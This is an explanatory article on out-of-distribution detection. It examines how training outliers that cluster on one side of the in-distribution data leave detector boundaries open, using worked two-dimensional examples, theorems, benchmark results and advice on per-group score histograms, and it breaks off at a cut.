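# How clustered training outliers weaken out-of-distribution detectors: locally compact boundaries, overlapping scores and remedies

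## How a detector learns from example outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will eventually receive a picture of a fox or a house, and a useful system flags that picture instead of labelling it a cat. Inputs of the kind the classifier learned to recognise are called in-distribution (ID) data.

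Many detectors also train on examples of non-ID material, called outliers, drawn from a large unlabelled collection of images or text. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses "outlier" only for training examples and "OOD" only for test inputs. The distinction is useful because training outliers seldom come from the same source as the OOD inputs a detector receives in use.

### Confident answers to foreign inputs

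Ordinary training rests on what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption: no classes exist beyond those in the data. The assumption is built into the output layer. For an input $x$ the network computes one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

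The class probabilities sum to one for any input $x$, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs divides all the probability between those two classes even when $x$ is a picture of a house. The split depends only on the difference between the two logits, which the training loss does not directly constrain away from the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common family of networks can become almost certain of a class on inputs far from the training data. A network with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear, up to a constant, inside each. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there.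 Each logit then changes linearly with the multiplier, so the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin and the probability of its class tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes share the same slopes within a region.

The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded, but the same paper includes measurements on images. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class an average probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images. The average was still 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. An even split over ten classes would give 0.1.

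### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher for inputs more like ID data. It accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x)\geq\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and rejects it as OOD otherwise. The simplest score is the top softmax probability. Since the OOD inputs aren't known in advance, practitioners usually set $\tau$ using ID data alone, so that the detector accepts 95% of it.

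FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold lets 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 ID inputs and 1,000 OOD inputs, and the threshold is set at the 51st lowest ID score, so that 50 ID inputs fall below it and 950 pass. Suppose also that 700 of the OOD inputs score lower than every ID input, while the scores of the other 300 are spread exactly as the ID scores are. The threshold rejects all 700 and accepts 95% of the 300, which is 285. FPR95 is therefore 285 out of 1,000, or 28.5%.

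AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The example contains a million ID–OOD pairs. The ID input scores higher in all 700,000 pairs that include one of the 700 low-scoring OOD inputs, and in half of the 300,000 pairs that include one of the 300 OOD inputs that look like ID data. That makes 850,000 of the million pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

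AUROC can improve while FPR95 gets worse. If the scores of the 300 troublesome inputs drop to just above the threshold, below those of nearly all the accepted ID inputs, FPR95 rises slightly, to 30%, while AUROC jumps to about 0.985. Someone who read only the AUROC would think the detector was almost perfect, even though it would still accept three in ten OOD inputs.

Papers differ on which class counts as "positive", and FPR95 figures that use different conventions are not comparable. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

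### Three losses for outliers

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gave the standard remedy for misplaced confidence its name, outlier exposure. The network goes on learning its classes, and a second term in the training loss pushes down the scores of example outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\big[L_{\text{out}}(x')\big]$$

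The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second job counts (0.5 in the paper's image experiments). With CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, ten epochs of this fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 73.1% to 87.9%. Detection also improved on images unlike the training outliers. For example, a house-number classifier whose training outliers were all natural photographs got better at rejecting emojis.

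Three choices of outlier loss are in common use. The original one gives each outlier a *uniform label*, a target of $1/K$ for every class:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x')=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')$$

This loss is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes, and the detection score is still the top softmax probability. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that the even target erases real resemblances, such as between a school bus and a truck, and they replace it with a softer target.

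The *absent-category loss* adds an output for "none of the above". The classifier now has $K+1$ classes, every outlier carries the label $K+1$, and the score is whatever probability remains for the real classes:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x')=-\log p(K+1\mid x'),\qquad S(x)=1-p(K+1\mid x)$$

The *energy loss* of Liu and colleagues works on the logits before the softmax. With the softmax temperature set to 1, the energy of an input is

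$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

and the score is $-E(x)$, so ID data should have low energy. (Valdenegro-Toro's notes put the sign the other way round, with OOD inputs lower.) Energy keeps information about the overall size of the logits that the softmax throws away. In one pair of images from the paper, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number got top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which no threshold could usefully separate, but scores of 11.19 and 7.11 under negative energy.

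For training, the energy loss sets two margins, a ceiling $m_{\text{in}}$ for ID data and a floor $m_{\text{out}}$ for outliers, and penalises only the inputs on the wrong side:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

This whole expression, weighted by 0.1 in their experiments, takes the place of the outlier term. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were $-23$ and $-5$. An ID image with energy $-20$ then costs 9, an outlier at $-7$ costs 4, and an outlier at $-4$ costs nothing at all. (These margins come from the paper's appendix. Its main text lists the search ranges for the two the wrong way round.)

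Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class did worse than those with uniform labels, but later results don't rank the losses as clearly. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained with all three losses on randomly drawn outliers in two settings. The first used CIFAR-100 as ID data and a pool of 300,000 small web images. The second used ten classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, as ID data and 990 other ImageNet classes as the pool. The figures are averages over several OOD test sets.

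| | Uniform labels | Absent category | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: FPR95 | 47.1% | 39.9% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-100: accuracy on the ID classes | 74.4% | 75.1% | 68.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes: FPR95 | 23.8% | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The ranking of the losses reverses between the two settings. On CIFAR-100, the energy loss achieved a low FPR95, but its classification accuracy was about seven points below the 75.6% reached by the network trained without outliers. So the choice of loss alone determines little about overall performance. All three losses act on the network's outputs, as does most later work on outlier exposure, according to *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

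### The auxiliary pool

Outliers come from an auxiliary pool, a large unlabelled collection with anything belonging to the ID classes removed. For the CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset scraped from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the web corpus C4 as an example. It also notes that some tasks have no such pool. A factory can easily record healthy machines, but defects are rare, and varied recordings of them are hard to collect.

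Where a pool does exist, it is usually far too big to use whole. Tiny Images has 1,600 outliers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs with 128 ID images and 256 outliers in each batch, which comes to about 100,000 outliers per epoch and a million in all, a little over 1% of the pool. Training therefore requires choosing which outliers to use, either deliberately or at random.

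A second reason to choose outliers selectively is that most of the pool contributes little to training. An outlier whose energy is already above $m_{\text{out}}$ adds zero to the energy loss. Under the other two losses, its influence fades more gradually. With uniform labels, for example, the gradient on logit $k$ is $p(k\mid x')-1/K$, which vanishes as the prediction becomes uniform. Chen and colleagues argue that random draws consist largely of such easy cases and leave the boundary between ID and OOD data loose. They therefore drew 400,000 candidates in each epoch and used the current model's scores to choose which 100,000 to keep. The simplest form of this selection, greedy sampling, takes the highest-scoring outliers wherever they lie.

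But an outlier's usefulness depends on more than its difficulty. Valdenegro-Toro advises against training on OOD data unless the user knows what kind to expect, arguing that a network trained to tell one OOD dataset from the ID data will do well on that dataset and fail on others. Early experiments support this for narrow sets of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Using CIFAR-10 images as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either.

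The variety of the training outliers mattered more than their number. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes gave an average AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of detection quality) of 78.5%, compared with 85.1% for thirty classes and 85.3% for fifty. Reducing the Tiny Images outliers to 50,000 barely lowered detection quality. A small sample can therefore be enough, provided the sample itself is varied, because the detector trains only on the sample and not on the broader pool it came from.

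The difference between known and unknown outliers also matters for testing. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, includes a model with an explicit OOD class and treats it as a kind of upper bound, reachable when the OOD distribution is known and labelled in advance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, keeps that advantage out of ordinary comparisons by requiring that training outliers and OOD test images share no categories. The benchmark's first version allowed overlap.

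### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Test sets for OOD detection are usually either near-OOD, with content that closely resembles ID data, or far-OOD, with content that plainly differs from it. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defined near-OOD images as differing from ID images only in meaning, and far-OOD images as also differing visibly in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD because both show everyday objects, and they count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

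That rule stops working on ImageNet, because almost anything resembles one of its thousand classes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. "Near" on an ImageNet benchmark therefore means "hard" by construction, so citing the results as evidence that near inputs are harder would be circular. The line between near and far is a convenience in any case. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) cites recent work that treats the change in meaning as continuous and grades test sets by degree.

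Both labels describe how far an input lies from the ID data, but not in which direction.

### What "compact" means

The detector's threshold sets a boundary around the ID data in the network's internal feature space. The boundary is compact where it runs close to the data and loose where it encloses empty space, and the detector accepts any OOD input that falls in that space. Jiang and colleagues call a boundary globally compact when it fits tightly on every side, and locally compact when it fits tightly only where training outliers were present. This usage is unrelated to local compactness in topology.

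Elsewhere in the field, "compact" describes the in-distribution (ID) data rather than the boundary around it. The survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses the word for methods such as SIREN and CIDER, which pull the ID examples of each class into a tight cluster. Tight clusters may make a close boundary easier to draw, but they don't guarantee one.

A detector can have a wide gap between its average ID and OOD scores even if its boundary leaves part of the ID region open. Wan and colleagues call this gap the separability margin and measure it as the mean ID score minus the mean OOD score. Suppose that ID inputs average 0.9, that 700 of 1,000 OOD inputs score 0, and that the other 300 also average 0.9. The OOD mean is then 0.27 and the margin is 0.63, which looks large even though 30% of the OOD inputs pass through the open part of the boundary.

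## How clustered training outliers leave parts of the boundary open

A training outlier lowers a detector's scores mainly around itself. If all the outliers lie on one side of the ID data, scores fall steeply on that side, but elsewhere they can stay as high as those of the ID data. Even an ideal detector, with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, would leave the boundary open on the other sides. A real network must also score inputs from regions that contained neither ID data nor outliers during training.

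### The score that minimises the training loss

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the ID data at an input $x$, and $q(x)$ the density of the outliers that the network trains on. Suppose the detector outputs a probability $s$ that $x$ is ID and learns by cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. With $c$ outliers for every ID example, the point $x$ contributes

$$-p(x)\log s-c\,q(x)\log(1-s)$$

to the expected loss. This is smallest at

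$$s^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+c\,q(x)}$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) starts from this formula, which does not include the OOD inputs that the detector will meet in use. Its score is guaranteed to be optimal only if those inputs have the same distribution as the training outliers.

Because only the ratio of the ID and outlier densities matters, $s^*$ is close to 0 where outliers are plentiful and ID data scarce, but close to 1 where outliers are almost absent, even if ID data are rare there too. Changing $c$ changes the scores but not their order, so FPR95 and AUROC stay the same. Adding more outliers of the same kind therefore can't close an opening, at least for an ideal detector.

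Where both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and every score gives the same loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. In theory, uniform random noise does this, since it can produce any image. But it almost never produces anything like a photograph, so too few outliers fall in that region to affect training there. When they trained a detector to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, it separated the two perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 45.9% on seven other test sets, slightly worse than guessing.

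All three losses from the previous section lead back to $s^*$. With the absent-category loss, the ideal score is $s^*(x)$ itself. With the energy loss it is

$$s^*(x)\,(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{out}}$$

which, for the CIFAR-10 margins of $-23$ and $-5$, runs from 5 where there are only outliers to 23 where there are none. With uniform labels it is

$$s^*(x)\Big[\max_k p(k\mid x,\text{ID})-\tfrac{1}{K}\Big]+\tfrac{1}{K}$$

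where $p(k\mid x,\text{ID})$ is the probability of class $k$ for an ID input at $x$. If there are no outliers near $x$, then $s^*(x)=1$ and this reduces to the classifier's ordinary top probability. So on an uncovered side, uniform labels leave the detector no better than a classifier that never saw an outlier. That still gives some protection, because an input halfway between two classes gets a lowish score. Under the other two losses, the same input would get the maximum.

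These are results about the optimum, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real training may approach it extremely slowly.

### One cluster of outliers in two dimensions

Take ID data from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian with its centre at (0,0), and equally many outliers from a Gaussian of the same shape with its centre at (4,0). The ideal log-odds that a point is ID are

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{(x_1-4)^2+x_2^2}{2}-\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2}=8-4x_1$$

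The vertical coordinate cancels out. Since 95% of the ID data has $x_1$ below 1.645, the threshold that accepts 95% of it is $8-4\times1.645$, or about 1.4. The boundary is the vertical line $x_1=1.645$, and the detector accepts everything to its left.

The point (4,0) scores $-8$, so the detector rejects it. The point (0,4) is just as far from the centre of the ID data but scores 8, the same as the centre itself, (0,0). The point (−4,0) scores 24, higher than the centre. ID data are rare that far out. Of 50,000 ID points, only about 17 would lie more than 4 units from the centre in any direction. But a training outlier at (−4,0) would be even rarer, because it would be eight standard deviations from the centre of the training outliers, so the odds favour ID by about 26 billion to one.

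Now divide the same number of outliers equally among four clusters, at (4,0), (−4,0), (0,4) and (0,−4). The log-odds become

$$8-\ln\!\left[\frac{\cosh 4x_1+\cosh 4x_2}{2}\right]$$

At each of the four centres, one cosh term is about $e^{16}/2$ and the other is 1, so the score is $8-(16-\ln 4)$, or about $-6.6$. The 95% threshold is now about 0.4. The table shows how each detector treats OOD inputs drawn from a unit Gaussian at each position.

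| Centre of the OOD inputs | Score at the centre, one outlier cluster | Share accepted | Score at the centre, four outlier clusters | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | −8 | 0.9% | −6.6 | 4% |
| (0,4) | 8 | 95% | −6.6 | 4% |
| (0,−4) | 8 | 95% | −6.6 | 4% |
| (−4,0) | 24 | 100% | −6.6 | 4% |

Averaged over the four positions, FPR95 falls from 73% to 4%. The AUROC of the one-cluster detector is exactly 0.5, the value for guessing.

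The one-cluster detector outperforms the four-cluster detector on the right-hand side, where its training outliers were. Both detectors may reject 5% of the ID data. The one-cluster detector rejects all of its 5% on the right, so its boundary there is only 1.6 units from the centre. The four-cluster detector spreads its 5% over all sides, so its boundary is 2.2 units from the centre. A test that used only inputs like the one-cluster detector's training outliers would therefore favour that detector, which is the wrong choice.

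With four clusters, the boundary is still not perfectly even. It is 2.2 units from the centre along the axes but 2.9 along the diagonals, where fewer outliers are nearby.

### Where there is no data at all

In the example, Gaussian tails give every point some density, so the formula has a value everywhere. Real datasets lack these tails, so there would be no ID data or outliers at (−100,0), and the score there would depend on how the network extrapolates from the regions where it had training data.

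A theorem by Hein and colleagues describes this extension for ReLU networks. Far enough along a ray, the output whose logit has the largest slope receives nearly all the probability. This also applies to an absent-category output. The detector rejects distant inputs in a given direction if that output has the largest slope, but accepts them with growing confidence if a real class does.

A network that fitted the one-cluster example exactly would give (−100,0) log-odds of 408 in favour of ID. With four clusters, the ideal log-odds far from the centre are roughly $9.4-4\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$, which falls with distance in every direction. The outliers on each side therefore help determine whether the score rises or falls beyond them, even at points far away.

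Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, make this argument for networks with a reject class, their name for the absent category. They expect such a network to assign every distant region to the reject class if the training outliers follow the edge of the ID data well enough, though they say they can't prove it. In their test, the ID data formed two Gaussian clusters, the training outliers lay close by, and the test points came from a much larger square. The network with a reject class rejected the distant points, but a network trained with uniform labels for the outliers was highly confident about many of them. Both networks worked when the training outliers came from the whole square.

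Other architectures' scores behave differently far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the farther an input is from the training points, give each of the $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$ far from the data. They know of no equivalent result for ReLU networks.

These limits don't apply directly to images, but two experiments with a single kind of outlier show a similar failure with them. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with uniform labels on house numbers from SVHN. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID data, it rejected 99.8% of new house numbers but only 9.9% of photographs from TinyImageNet. The same kind of classifier trained without outliers rejected 13.6% of those photographs.

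Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a detector with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, sharing layers between the detector and the classifier. It rejected every house number but accepted 95.7% of classroom photographs and 100% of uniform noise. The same kind of detector trained with Tiny Images as outliers accepted 1.7% of the classrooms and none of the noise. Multiplying the house-number detector's score by the classifier's top probability cut the accepted noise to zero and the accepted classrooms to 55%, so the classifier's confidence can partly make up for outliers missing from training. This isn't reliable, because with CIFAR-100 as ID data the combined score still accepted all the noise.

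The two papers explain the failure differently. Lee and colleagues suspect that house numbers don't cover the OOD inputs in the test. Bitterwolf and colleagues blame the distance between house numbers and CIFAR-10, which makes the training task so easy that the network learns only features specific to house numbers. Since house numbers are distant from CIFAR-10 and all of one kind, neither experiment can distinguish between the two explanations.

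### A theorem about the worst direction

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, isolate the effect of direction in a simple model. ID inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance $\sigma^2 I$. OOD inputs come from a Gaussian of the same shape with mean $a$, whose length $\alpha$ is fixed but whose direction is unknown during training. The test data are half ID and half OOD. The risk of a detector $f$ is its error rate for the worst possible direction:

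$$R(f)=\sup_{\|a\|=\alpha}\Pr\big[f\text{ misclassifies a test input}\big]$$

The theorem assumes that $\sigma$ is close to 0, so each group is almost a single point. If all the training outliers come from one Gaussian with mean $a'$, the best detector for the training data has a worst-case error of 50%. If they come from infinitely many Gaussians, with means spread uniformly over the sphere of radius $\alpha$, the worst-case error is 0.

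The proof uses the same geometry as the two-dimensional example. With one group of outliers, the best boundary is a flat plane halfway between 0 and $a'$. An OOD group directly opposite $a'$ lies on the ID side of that plane, so the detector misses every OOD input. Its error is 50% rather than 100% because the other half of the test data is ID, which it classifies correctly. With outliers all around the ID data, the best boundary is a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$, and every possible OOD group lies outside it.

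A short calculation extends the result to a finite number of outlier groups at distance $\alpha$. The detector rejects an OOD group if its centre is nearer to the centre of some outlier group than to 0, which requires an angle of less than 60° between the two groups. In a plane, four groups at right angles are enough, since every direction is within 45° of one of them. But the number needed grows exponentially with dimension, and covering every direction in 100 dimensions requires more than three million groups.

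So the theorem can't be applied directly in practice. No training set will surround its ID data in the high-dimensional feature space of a real network, and real OOD inputs don't come from an opponent who looks for the least protected direction. The theorem also assumes a single known distance $\alpha$, which practitioners don't have. But it does show that a detector can fail completely even when it is optimal for its training data, so a better optimiser or longer training wouldn't fix the failure.

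### How greedy sampling bunches the outliers

The greedy rule of keeping the highest-scoring outliers can concentrate them on one side of the ID data. Networks tend to give similar images similar scores, so if the model confuses one kind of pool image with ID data, many images of that kind will rank near the top together. The rule doesn't lower an image's rank when many similar images are already selected.

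Jiang and colleagues measured the imbalance with CIFAR-100 as ID data. They grouped a pool of 300,000 web images into six clusters by their features, then compared how many outliers greedy sampling took from each. One cluster supplied nearly twice as many as another. That is a tilt and not a collapse onto one side, although six clusters are coarse enough to hide tighter bunching inside each. (A harsher test in the same paper, with every outlier from a single cluster, left more OOD inputs with scores close to those of ID data.)

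Training usually involves many selections, though, and a later one may correct an earlier one. In the two-dimensional example, if the pool forms a ring of radius 4 and the first selection is bunched around (4,0), the resulting model gives its highest score on the ring to (−4,0). Greedy sampling therefore selects next from the most open side.

The result depends on how much the network retains from the earlier selection. If it learns from both selections equally, its ideal log-odds are $8-\ln\cosh 4x_1$. The highest scores on the ring are now at (0,4) and (0,−4), and a third selection there closes the boundary. But if the new outliers completely replace the old ones, the log-odds become $8+4x_1$. The opening just moves to the right-hand side, and the next selection will move it back.

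Greedy selection can also concentrate on hard outliers after the boundary has closed. Suppose the pool has a fifth cluster at (2,0), which overlaps the ID data, and the network trains equally on all five. The ideal score is then about $-0.5$ at (2,0) but about $-6.4$ or lower at the other four centres. Further training cannot lower the fifth cluster's scores to that level, because the ID data in that region receive the same scores. The next selection will therefore come mostly from the fifth cluster, even though the boundary needs outliers on its other sides to stay closed. If the network forgets the other four clusters, their scores rise until they are selected again.

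Retraining can correct the bunching or sustain it. Retraining is more likely to correct it if the pool has outliers on the open sides, the network retains what it learned from earlier selections, and few pool images are nearly indistinguishable from ID data.

The available experiments test this only indirectly. The greedy method of Chen and colleagues makes a new selection every epoch, so it has many chances to correct earlier selections. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it still ended with an average FPR95 of 50.2% on CIFAR-100 with the pool of 300,000 web images, against 39.9% for random sampling with the same loss. Its AUROC was still rising at epoch 100, so some slow correction may have been under way. With a larger pool of shrunken ImageNet pictures, the gap almost vanished, at 8.0% against 7.6%. A direct test would compare a fixed greedy selection with one that changes every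 epoch, and record which clusters the outliers come from during training.

Results that Bitterwolf and colleagues report for the full Tiny Images pool suggest an uneven boundary rather than a uniformly poor one. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the greedy method accepted 24.7% of house numbers, compared with 35.7% for a detector trained on random outliers with an absent category. The greedy method accepted 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images, which resemble the ID data much more closely, compared with 81.6% for the other detector. The two detectors used different network architectures, however, so the selection rule may not fully explain these differences.

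### Close to the data, on every side

Outliers that lie close to the ID data are useful, so it makes sense to select them, as greedy sampling does. The problem is having them on only some sides of the data.

Lee and colleagues showed early on why it helps to have outliers close to the ID data. They trained a small network on two ID classes in a plane, with 100 outliers. The network remained overconfident in places just outside the ID data when the outliers came from a square 100 units wide, but was confident only where there was ID data when the square was 40 units wide. Using more outliers from the wider square would also have worked, but in the space of images the number needed may be impractically large.

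A second theorem by Mirzaei and colleagues treats closeness formally. It keeps the Gaussian model, with $\sigma=1$, and allows an attacker to shift each input slightly. For outliers at least as far out as the OOD inputs, and in a fixed direction, the error grows as the outliers move farther away. Without an attacker, the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\|a\|\cos\theta-\frac{\|a'\|}{2}\right)$$

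where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $\theta$ is the angle between the OOD inputs and the outliers. Take OOD inputs at distance 4. Outliers at the same distance and in the same direction leave 2.3% of them undetected. Moving the outliers twice as far out raises the figure to 50%. Keeping them at distance 4 but turning them through 90° raises it to 97.7%.

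The effect of distance in this formula comes from placing the cut-off halfway between the ID data and the outliers. It disappears if the threshold is instead set to accept 95% of ID data. With outliers at (8,0) in the earlier example, the log-odds are $32-8x_1$, and the boundary is again at $x_1=1.645$. The effect of direction remains, because the boundary is still a straight line that leaves the other sides of the ID data open. In this model, an ideal detector with such a threshold is therefore affected by the outliers' coverage but not by their closeness. Closeness matters in practice because training is finite. A network can separate distant outliers from the ID data in many ways with almost no loss, and most of these solutions leave the boundary loose.

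The idea that outliers should meet both conditions goes back to work on generating them artificially. Lee and colleagues wanted outliers near the edge of the ID data and hoped that the effect of these outliers "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) describe the same intuition in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*. Lee and colleagues generated their outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates examples and another tries to tell them from real data. They added a term that favours examples about which the classifier is uncertain. Together, the GAN objective and this term push the generated examples towards the edge of the ID data.

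Neither pressure spreads the examples along that edge, so a generator can satisfy both by always producing outliers at one hard spot. In the demonstration by Lee and colleagues, the examples surrounded the ID data, but the classifier guiding the generator had already trained on outliers from the surrounding region. Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without first training the classifier on those outliers. Even after much tuning, the generated outliers lay close to the ID data but missed parts of its edge, and they were too similar to improve detection much.

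*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), a second paper by the same group, states the full requirement that outliers should be close to the boundary of the ID data and cover it. It credits the idea to Lee and colleagues, although they argue mostly for closeness. They discuss coverage when explaining the poor results with house numbers, and there they mean coverage of the OOD test data.

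To meet both conditions, the second paper starts from the ID examples. The method assumes that images of a class lie on a thin curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and it learns that surface with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. It makes some outliers by moving each training image a short way off the surface, and others by taking points on the surface at the edge of the region that the ID data occupies. Because every training image is a starting point, the outliers can't all cluster in one place.

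With handwritten digits as ID data, this method accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters at the usual threshold, compared with 31.0% for the GAN method. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, as ID data, it accepted 4.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 87.4%. It had no advantage with the digits 0 to 4 as ID data, accepting 23.0% of the digits 5 to 9, compared with 21.9% for the GAN method. The new method also replaced uniform labels with a reject class, so better coverage may account for only part of the gains.

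Covering all the directions would still take many outliers. A digit image has 784 pixels and the learned surface has 8 dimensions, which leaves 776 independent directions off the surface at every training image. Vernekar and colleagues found that a small number of outliers per image was enough for these results, but they tested only small greyscale pictures.

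## Reading the score histograms

When a detector's boundary is open on one side, OOD inputs on that side score as high as ID inputs, so the two overlap in a histogram of scores instead of the OOD inputs falling to the left. The same overlap appears if ID and OOD data are hard for any detector to tell apart, if the classifier makes mistakes on its own ID inputs, or if the auxiliary pool contains ID images. A single histogram of all the scores does not show which of these causes is responsible.

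### One group of outliers against six

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of clustered outliers using CIFAR-100 as ID data and the same six groups of web images in which they measured greedy sampling's imbalance. They formed the groups with K-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre. The points were image features from a separate network trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, so the grouping did not depend on the detector under test.

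They then built two outlier sets of the same size, a *biased* set drawn from a single group and a *uniform* set drawn evenly from all six. They trained a DenseNet-101, a standard image network, with each set and scored inputs by one minus the absent-category probability. The OOD inputs came from six test sets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and four sets of scene photographs (Places365, iSUN, and a cropped and a shrunken version of LSUN).

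The detector trained on the uniform set had a much lower FPR95 than the one trained on the biased set. In a histogram pooling the six test sets, the detector trained on the biased set gave more OOD inputs high scores, close to those of the ID data. Jiang and colleagues link these extra high-scoring inputs to a locally compact boundary.

The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the two sets were the same size and neither was weighted towards outliers that were difficult for the model. Distance could still explain part of the result if the single group happened to lie unusually far from the ID data. Repeating the biased arm with each of the six groups in turn would test this.

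The result is weaker evidence about greedy sampling, which motivated the experiment. Greedy sampling drew nearly twice as many outliers from one group as from another. If those two groups were the extremes and the other four fell evenly between them, the largest group supplied about 22% of the outliers. It supplied 17% of the uniform set and would supply all of a biased set drawn from that group. Greedy sampling is therefore much closer to uniform sampling than to biased sampling. The experiment shows that extreme bunching does harm, but not how much of greedy sampling's poor performance comes from its milder imbalance.

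The histogram also doesn't show where a gap is, because it would look the same whether the extra high-scoring inputs all came from one test set or a few came from each.

Jiang and colleagues' formal definition of diversity doesn't help here either. It is the average distance from each chosen outlier to the nearest other one, which measures how far apart the outliers are but not whether they surround the ID data. Widely spaced outliers would count as diverse even if they were all on one side of the data, while pairs of near-duplicates on every side would not.

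### One histogram for each group

Pooling the OOD scores hides differences between groups, as the earlier two-dimensional example shows. Its ID data is centred at (0,0) and all its training outliers are around (4,0). The detector's ID scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. The four OOD groups each also have a standard deviation of 4, but their means are −8 on the side with the outliers, 8 on the two neighbouring sides and 24 on the opposite side.

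In a histogram that pools all the OOD inputs, half of them overlap the ID scores, a quarter score lower and a quarter score higher. Separate histograms for each OOD group make it clear which sides of the ID data the detector's boundary leaves open, because two groups' scores coincide exactly with the ID scores and a third group scores higher.

Real OOD inputs don't come with coordinates, so whoever tests the detector has to supply the groups. A workable procedure is as follows.

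1. Set the threshold once, on ID inputs that the network did not train on, and keep it for every group.
2. Divide the OOD inputs by source, and divide large sources further by their features. Take the features from a different network, since the detector may have merged the very inputs that need separating.
3. Draw the ID histogram and one histogram per group on the same axis, with the same bins, each scaled to its own total. If the scores pile up near 0 or 1, plot their log-odds instead. This spreads out the crowded ends without changing any decision.
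4. Mark the threshold and count the inputs in each group that score at or above it.
5. Look at the accepted inputs, and count the training outliers that had similar features.

Dividing sources further can reveal hidden failures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined ImageNet classifiers on Textures, a test set with dozens of kinds of surface. On the "striped" class alone, every logit-based score that they tried did about as well as guessing, which an average over all the textures would have hidden. These classifiers had not trained on outliers, so the choice of training outliers did not cause the failure.

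Suppose a test has six feature groups of 200 OOD inputs each, and two detectors accept the following numbers of these inputs.

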